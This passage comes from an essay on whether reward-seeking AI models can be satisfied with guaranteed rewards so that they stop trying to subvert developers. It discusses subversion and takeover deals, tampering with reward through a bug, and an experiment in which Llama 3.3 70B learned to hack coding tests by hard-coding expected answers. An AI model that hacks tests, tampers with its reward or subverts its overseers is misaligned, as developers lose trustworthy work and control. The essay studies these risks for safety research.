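and otherwise nothing. If the developers catch it subverting them, *p* is 0. A model that scores 0.5 on the task has a 99.5% chance of the maximum. The developers don't need to know how the model values intermediate amounts, because the lottery never pays one. Mallen prefers sure payments where they work, since they vary less and are how people usually get paid.

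The fallback needs a maximum reward, but an open-ended drive may not have one. A lottery for a reward of 1,000 wouldn't satisfy a model that could use the bug described earlier to write itself a reward of a million. Capping the reward that developers will give doesn't limit how much the model would seek.

Developers could try offering the largest reward possible. If the model wants a high number in a particular memory location, the number format sets a limit, and the developers could write the largest number it allows. Training on such a reward might wreck the updated copy, but Mallen points out that this does no harm if nobody deploys that copy. The offer would satisfy even an open-ended drive until the model considered switching to a larger format. So an open-ended drive can be satisfied in practice only where something outside the model limits the supply of reward and the model believes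 that the limit will hold.

### A sure 1 against a small chance of 1,000

A model doesn't need a strict ceiling to turn down a risky gamble. Suppose it can have a sure reward of 1, or a 1% chance of 1,000 and otherwise 0. The gamble pays 10 on average. The table shows what three models would do, where *u*(*x*) is the value each places on a reward of *x*:

| Preference | Worth of the sure 1 | Worth of the gamble | Choice | Chance of 1,000 needed to change its mind |
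|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped: *u*(*x*) = *x* up to 1, then stays at 1 | 1 | 0.01 | Sure 1 | None is enough |
| Linear: *u*(*x*) = *x* | 1 | 10 | Gamble | Already above the 0.1% needed |
| Logarithmic: *u*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*) | 0.69 | 0.07 | Sure 1 | Above 10% |

The logarithmic preference has no ceiling, because doubling a large reward adds about 0.69 to its worth however large the reward is. But a reward of 1,000 is worth only about ten times as much as a reward of 1 to this model, so it refuses the gamble as firmly as a nearly satisfied model would. Diminishing returns can therefore deter subversion as a ceiling would, as long as subversion is unlikely to succeed.

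They do it less well once subversion is likely to succeed. The logarithmic model gives up a guaranteed 1 when its chance of getting 1,000 passes 10%, far below the 99% that Mallen aims for. Raising the guaranteed amount to 100 moves the switching point to 67%, but also raising the prize to a million lowers it to 33%.

A preference such as *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) resists large prizes better. Like the sigmoid described earlier, it keeps rising toward a limit, here 1, without reaching it. A guaranteed 99 is worth 0.99, so the model would not give it up for a less than 99% chance at a prize of any size. A preference needs some upper limit to meet Mallen's standard against every possible prize.

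Mallen's procedure would produce an *S* for all of these models. He defines the gamble's prize as something cheap that the developers are willing to give, so it has a largest possible size, and *S* only has to match a 99% chance of that. With a neutral outcome of 0, the results would be:

| Largest reward on offer | *S* if capped | *S* if logarithmic | *S* if linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
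| 1,000 | 0.99 | 933 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | About 871,000 | 990,000 |

Developers who never offered more than 1 would find the same *S* for each model and might conclude that each could be satisfied with little reward. If they raised the largest offer, the capped model's *S* would stay the same, while the other models' *S* would rise with the offer. A single measurement of *S* is therefore weak evidence of satiation. The evidence is much better if *S* stays the same as the offers grow, at least for the range of offers tested.

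### Beating the other attempts

If the developers guaranteed a reward of 1 to all eight rollouts in a group, a drive to get full marks would be satisfied, and so would a drive only to pass. A drive to outscore the other rollouts would not be satisfied, because all eight would tie.

No choice of rewards could satisfy a drive for above-average reward in all eight rollouts of a group. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so if any rollout is above average, at least one must be below it. The developers could satisfy the drive in seven rollouts by giving them the same positive reward and giving the eighth 0. Raising the reward equally for all eight wouldn't help, because they would still be tied. A tie would satisfy a model that only minds scoring below other rollouts.

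A model might instead compare its reward with what it expected. A guaranteed reward then becomes the new expectation. Suppose the model expects 0.5, and after each reward its expectation moves a tenth of the way toward the amount it received. The first guaranteed reward of 1 exceeds its expectation by 0.5 and the second by 0.45. After 20 rewards, the surplus is down to 0.06. To keep the surplus at 0.5, the developers would have to raise the reward by 0.05 every time, reaching 2 by the 21st reward and continuing without limit. If they announced the increases in advance and the model believed them, even this would fail, because the model would expect each increase.

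This also breaks the procedure for finding *S*. Mallen assumes that a model's wishes in one task are independent of what happens in another, so that developers can run separate experiments. He notes that a wish to have one's weights stored permanently violates this assumption, because developers eventually either store them or don't. A drive to beat expectations also violates it if the model remembers earlier payments, since each payment in the experiment changes how large the next one must be.

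### A promised update or a fixed comparison

The sum is zero only because the training program subtracts the group's average. Developers could skip that step and promise the model in each of the eight rollouts an update computed as if its advantage were +1, whatever the other rollouts earned. Mallen thinks this could be a relatively cheap way to satisfy a model that wants its actions reinforced, provided the model doesn't care whether the updated copy does important work. He estimates that computing such updates for every output would raise the cost of running the model by about 70%.

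The promise wouldn't lose its effect through repetition alone. In ordinary training, reinforcing an action makes it more probable, which leaves less room to reinforce it further. But if the developers discard each updated copy, every episode begins with the same parameters, and the promised update stays the same size.

But whether the update satisfies the model depends on what the model seeks. If it seeks the largest possible update, its drive is still open-ended, but for update size instead of reward. An advantage of +1 would then fall short of +2.65, the most GRPO can give in a group of eight, and even further short of what the model could get by tampering with the program. If it seeks to outdo other attempts, an update that every attempt receives may not satisfy it, because no attempt comes out ahead.

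Developers could also hold the comparison fixed, either by adding a dummy attempt with a reward of 0 to every group, so that all the real rollouts beat the group average, or by comparing each rollout with an old version of the model. This prevents the baseline from rising, but it doesn't give the drive a maximum. If a model wants the largest possible margin, subtracting a constant from every reward changes none of its choices, so its drive becomes an ordinary open-ended one. A fixed comparison is enough only for a model that cares whether it beats the baseline, not by how much.

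### Habituation in people and animals

People often grow used to improvements in their lives and soon want more, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated this with simple learning agents. Their agents moved around a grid in which one square contained food, worth a reward of 1, and most others were worth 0. The researchers gave some agents a modified reward with one of these forms:

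- Expectation: the reward minus the agent's current estimate of the action's value, which changes as the agent learns
- Comparison: the reward minus a fixed aspiration level

Dubey and colleagues treat the modified reward as a crude measure of happiness. The happiness of the agent with the expectation-based reward rose slightly with its first few visits to the food, then levelled off. In a small example, the agent with the fixed comparison had an aspiration level of 0.95, so it received −0.95 on each empty square and +0.05 on the food. It therefore kept moving until it found the food, then stayed there and received +0.05 at every step.

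That agent looks satisfied because it had nowhere better to go. It subtracts the same 0.95 from the reward everywhere, so it would still have preferred a square worth 2 to one worth 1. The amount subtracted, called the aspiration level, also matters. If it is higher than any reward in the environment, the modified reward is always negative. If it is −0.1, the agent gets +0.1 on an empty square and may never look for food.

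Relative rewards helped these agents learn. In one simple environment, agents with the best fixed comparison averaged 2,097 units of food reward over 2,500 steps, compared with 1,447 for agents with the expectation-based reward and 1,322 for agents with the plain reward. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents whose reward combined expectation and comparison did best. This could explain why evolution would favor creatures that are hard to satisfy. It is less relevant to language models, because their training program already subtracts a baseline before each update, and training can benefit from that subtraction even if the policy places no value on relative success.

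Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, show mathematically that a signal can have a maximum and still be hard to satisfy for long. They treat happiness as a tool that evolution designed for comparing options. In their 2005 draft, happiness must stay between 0 and 1, and a person can't distinguish options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. If happiness could be arbitrarily large, evolution could make it rise so steeply with success that every difference was noticeable, and no comparison would be needed. Because the range is limited, evolution has to concentrate the differences where the person's real choices are.

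The best design in their model sets happiness to 1 when the outcome reaches a reference point and to 0 when it falls short. The reference point follows the outcome the person should currently be able to achieve. In one example it equals the person's previous outcome, so a hunter who gathers ten pieces of fruit is happy if the previous day's total was nine but not if it was eleven. In another it equals the average outcome among the person's peers. Average happiness is the same in every period, regardless of what the person achieved before.

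So a ceiling on an internal signal doesn't imply that a constant payment will keep the signal there. The model leaves open the case of a guaranteed payment that repeats exactly, where whether it keeps the signal at the ceiling depends on whether matching the reference point counts as success. Rayo and Becker had no reason to decide this, because chance affects every outcome in their setting and exact ties practically never occur.

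Their model also casts doubt on the attempt to use a dummy that always scores 0. When outcomes depend on both lasting individual advantages and shared luck, the best reference point adjusts to a person's standing among peers. If a neighbor becomes permanently richer, the envy fades after one period. By the same formula, a permanent lead over others stops producing happiness. An AI model that worked this way would get used to beating the dummy.

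Recordings from animals' brains show a similar pattern. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reviews experiments on monkeys' dopamine neurons, most of which fire briefly when an unexpected reward arrives. They respond more when the reward is better than predicted, less when it is worse, and not at all when the monkey fully predicted it. The same reward therefore stops activating them when it is repeated, and Schultz suggests this may be one reason people always need more. However, *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* mentions an earlier study in which 12% of the neurons still responded to fully predicted rewards.

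The neurons' response also resembles GRPO's advantage. In one experiment, each cue signaled that the monkey would receive either a smaller or a larger reward, with equal probability. The larger reward in each pair produced the same activation, even though the size of that reward differed tenfold between pairs. According to Schultz, the neurons in effect divided the difference between the actual and predicted reward by the standard deviation of the possible rewards.

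Yet monkeys still care about the amount of reward. Their dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a cue that predicts a larger or likelier reward. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* links the size of the response to how much the animal values extra juice, which may not be proportional to the volume. So an animal can learn from a relative signal and still choose according to how much reward each option offers. The same may be true of a policy trained with advantages, so the neurons are poor evidence that such a policy would want a high advantage.

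Another weakness of the analogy with habituation is that habituation depends on memory. People get used to a raise because they remember last month's pay, but a deployed model with fixed parameters has no memory of earlier episodes, so each guarantee is new to it. If it learned in training that calendar tasks usually earn a reward of 0.6, a guaranteed 1 might exceed its expectation every time. This would no longer hold if the model could read notes about past rewards, if the guarantee in the prompt itself raised its expectation, or if developers kept training it.

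### Training a satisfied model to work harder

Developers may well want to keep training a satisfied model, because it might put in less effort. Mallen believes a little training could plausibly restore its performance. His main concern is the "hedonic adaptation" mentioned earlier, which would leave the model discontented with any reward developers could easily provide, or much less worried about losing it.

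He gives the example of a deal in which the model would lose 50 times as much reward by getting caught as it could gain by taking over. Training the model to try hard might require it to weigh the possible gain heavily, so it would no longer treat the loss as 50 times more important.

Suppose the sure payment is worth 1 to the model and subversion could add a bonus worth at most 0.02. Ignoring any bonus it expects from honest work, the model needs a chance of success above 1/1.02, or 98%, before subversion is worth the risk. If training makes it value the same bonus at 0.5, the threshold falls to 67%. Training could also make the model work harder by reducing its dislike of effort, which would leave the threshold at 98%. The developers couldn't tell from better task scores which of these had happened.

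GRPO could make the problem worse. Suppose the developers guarantee a reward of at least 0.99 and use the last 0.01 to reward good work. If one rollout in eight gets 1.00 and the others get 0.99, normalization gives them the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0 would. The last hundredth then affects training as strongly as the original reward did, though the developers may think of it as a small bonus. If caring more about that hundredth led to better work, training would favor a model that cared a lot about it over one that cared only slightly.

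*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that reward seeking may be hard to remove from a capable model because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. By the same reasoning, they can't easily use reward to train a model to be content, since the highest-reward attempts will tend to come from models whose drives are still unsatisfied.

Mallen suggests that after training, developers readjust what they offer the model. This helps if the model now wants something else that is easy to provide, but not if nothing easy to provide would satisfy it anymore. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he adds that training models on their everyday work would make satiation less effective, because developers could no longer rely on how a model generalizes to situations outside training.

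### Building in a desire that can be satisfied

Developers could also try to choose the drive before reinforcement learning begins. In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders Woodruff and Mallen argue that if flawed graders are going to reinforce some unintended motivation, it should be a harmless one that developers can later switch off. They name this motivation after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

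The motivation they propose is a desire to score well on the current task under what the model believes is the scoring rule. The score is what the work deserves under that rule, not a number stored in a computer. They compare this to a student who may take pride in work that deserves full marks even if the teacher writes down the wrong mark. A model with this desire would gain nothing from a bug that records a reward of 1,000. In deployment, the developers set the rule so that every response gets the maximum score, and say so in the prompt. The desire then gives the model no reason to prefer one action over another, so its other motivations, ideally helpful ones, determine what it does.

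The model must therefore believe what developers tell it about scoring, and its motivation must stay the same over a long deployment. Woodruff and Mallen would try to instill all this with documents, example reasoning or changes to the model's written character specification. Training on rewards from 0 to 1 doesn't distinguish between a bounded-score drive and an open-ended one. This supports the proposal, because training wouldn't push a bounded drive the model already has to become open-ended. It also means that high training rewards can't confirm that the drive is bounded.

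Woodruff and Mallen list several ways that guaranteeing a model's score could fail. Some reward hacking may be a reflex, such as always exiting a program early so that its tests appear to pass, and a guaranteed score wouldn't stop that. The desire for score could crowd out the helpful motivations that are supposed to take over. And if the model learns its skills in pursuit of score, it may not use them fully once the score is certain.

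### The first experiment

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes a first test on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers began by training the model on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a mild desire for a score of 1. According to the documents, scores run from 0 to 1 and "A score of 1.5 is not better than 1." These documents made up about a quarter of the training text, and nearly all the rest was ordinary web text.

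The researchers then gave the model a supervised warm-start, training it to imitate worked examples. To make these, they took 200 programming problems, made their tests wrong, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses as PRISM-4. In one example, two tests require different answers for the same input. PRISM-4 reasons that an honest solution would score 0, says that its desire for score is unsatisfied, and writes code that just returns the expected answers. No program could pass both tests, so this hack fails too. None of the examples showed PRISM-4 with its desire satisfied.

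The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, in groups of eight, on 93 harder coding problems. One test in each problem contained an error, so a correct program received no reward. However, the prompt listed all the tests, so the model could get full reward by copying out the expected answers. The prompt also told the model that its desire for score was unsatisfied. After training, the researchers gave the model ten new problems with a prompt that guaranteed a score of 1.

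They compared this with inoculation prompting, which asks the model to hack during training in the hope that it won't do so when the request is absent. The approximate rates of hacking on the new problems were:

| Method | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| Documents, warm-start and guaranteed score | 10% |
| The same without the warm-start | 100% |
| Best inoculation prompt that asks for hacking in general | 50% |
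| Inoculation prompt that describes the exact hack | 0% |

The comparison favors the spillway method because the models given inoculation prompts had no preparatory training. A prompt that describes the exact hack is also less useful in practice, since developers who know the hack can usually filter it out.

Without the warm-start, the model hacked as often under the guarantee as it had in training. Text describing PRISM-4 as wanting only a score of 1 was apparently not enough to make the model act that way. The warm-start used the same kind of hack that the later training reinforced, but real developers may not know in advance which hacks their graders will reward.

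The warm-start may also have worked by leaving the model less to learn during reinforcement learning. After the warm-start, the model already hacked about 40% of the time when the prompt described its desire as unsatisfied, and almost never when the prompt guaranteed a score. Reinforcement learning only had to raise the 40% to about 100%. The researchers noticed that models that learned less hacking during reinforcement learning tended to hack less afterwards, though there were exceptions among the 95 runs.

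Commenters raised the more basic objection that the model may only have learned to tell two prompts apart. It hacked under the prompt it saw in training and mostly didn't under a different one, which could happen without any desire for score. They proposed repeating the experiment with two prompts unrelated to satisfaction, or with prompts that differ by only a few words. One also asked whether the warm-start would work as well without the documents.

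One of the experiment's results supports the objection. On simple tasks with correct tests, the model still hacked when the prompt said its desire was unsatisfied. An honest solution would have earned the full score there, so a model that wanted both to score highly and to be helpful should have written one. The researchers attribute this behavior to the warm-start examples, which always paired an unsatisfied desire with hacking.

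Even if the model acquired a desire for score, the experiment doesn't show that the desire has a ceiling. The deployment prompt said that the score would be 1 whatever the model did. A model that believed this would have no reason to hack even if it wanted unlimited score, because hacking couldn't change the score. A fixed score of 0 would also have removed the incentive. To test for satiation, the researchers would have to guarantee a score of at least 1 and let the model earn 1.5 by hacking. A model with the desire that the documents describe would ignore the extra half point, while one whose desire had no ceiling would try to get it.
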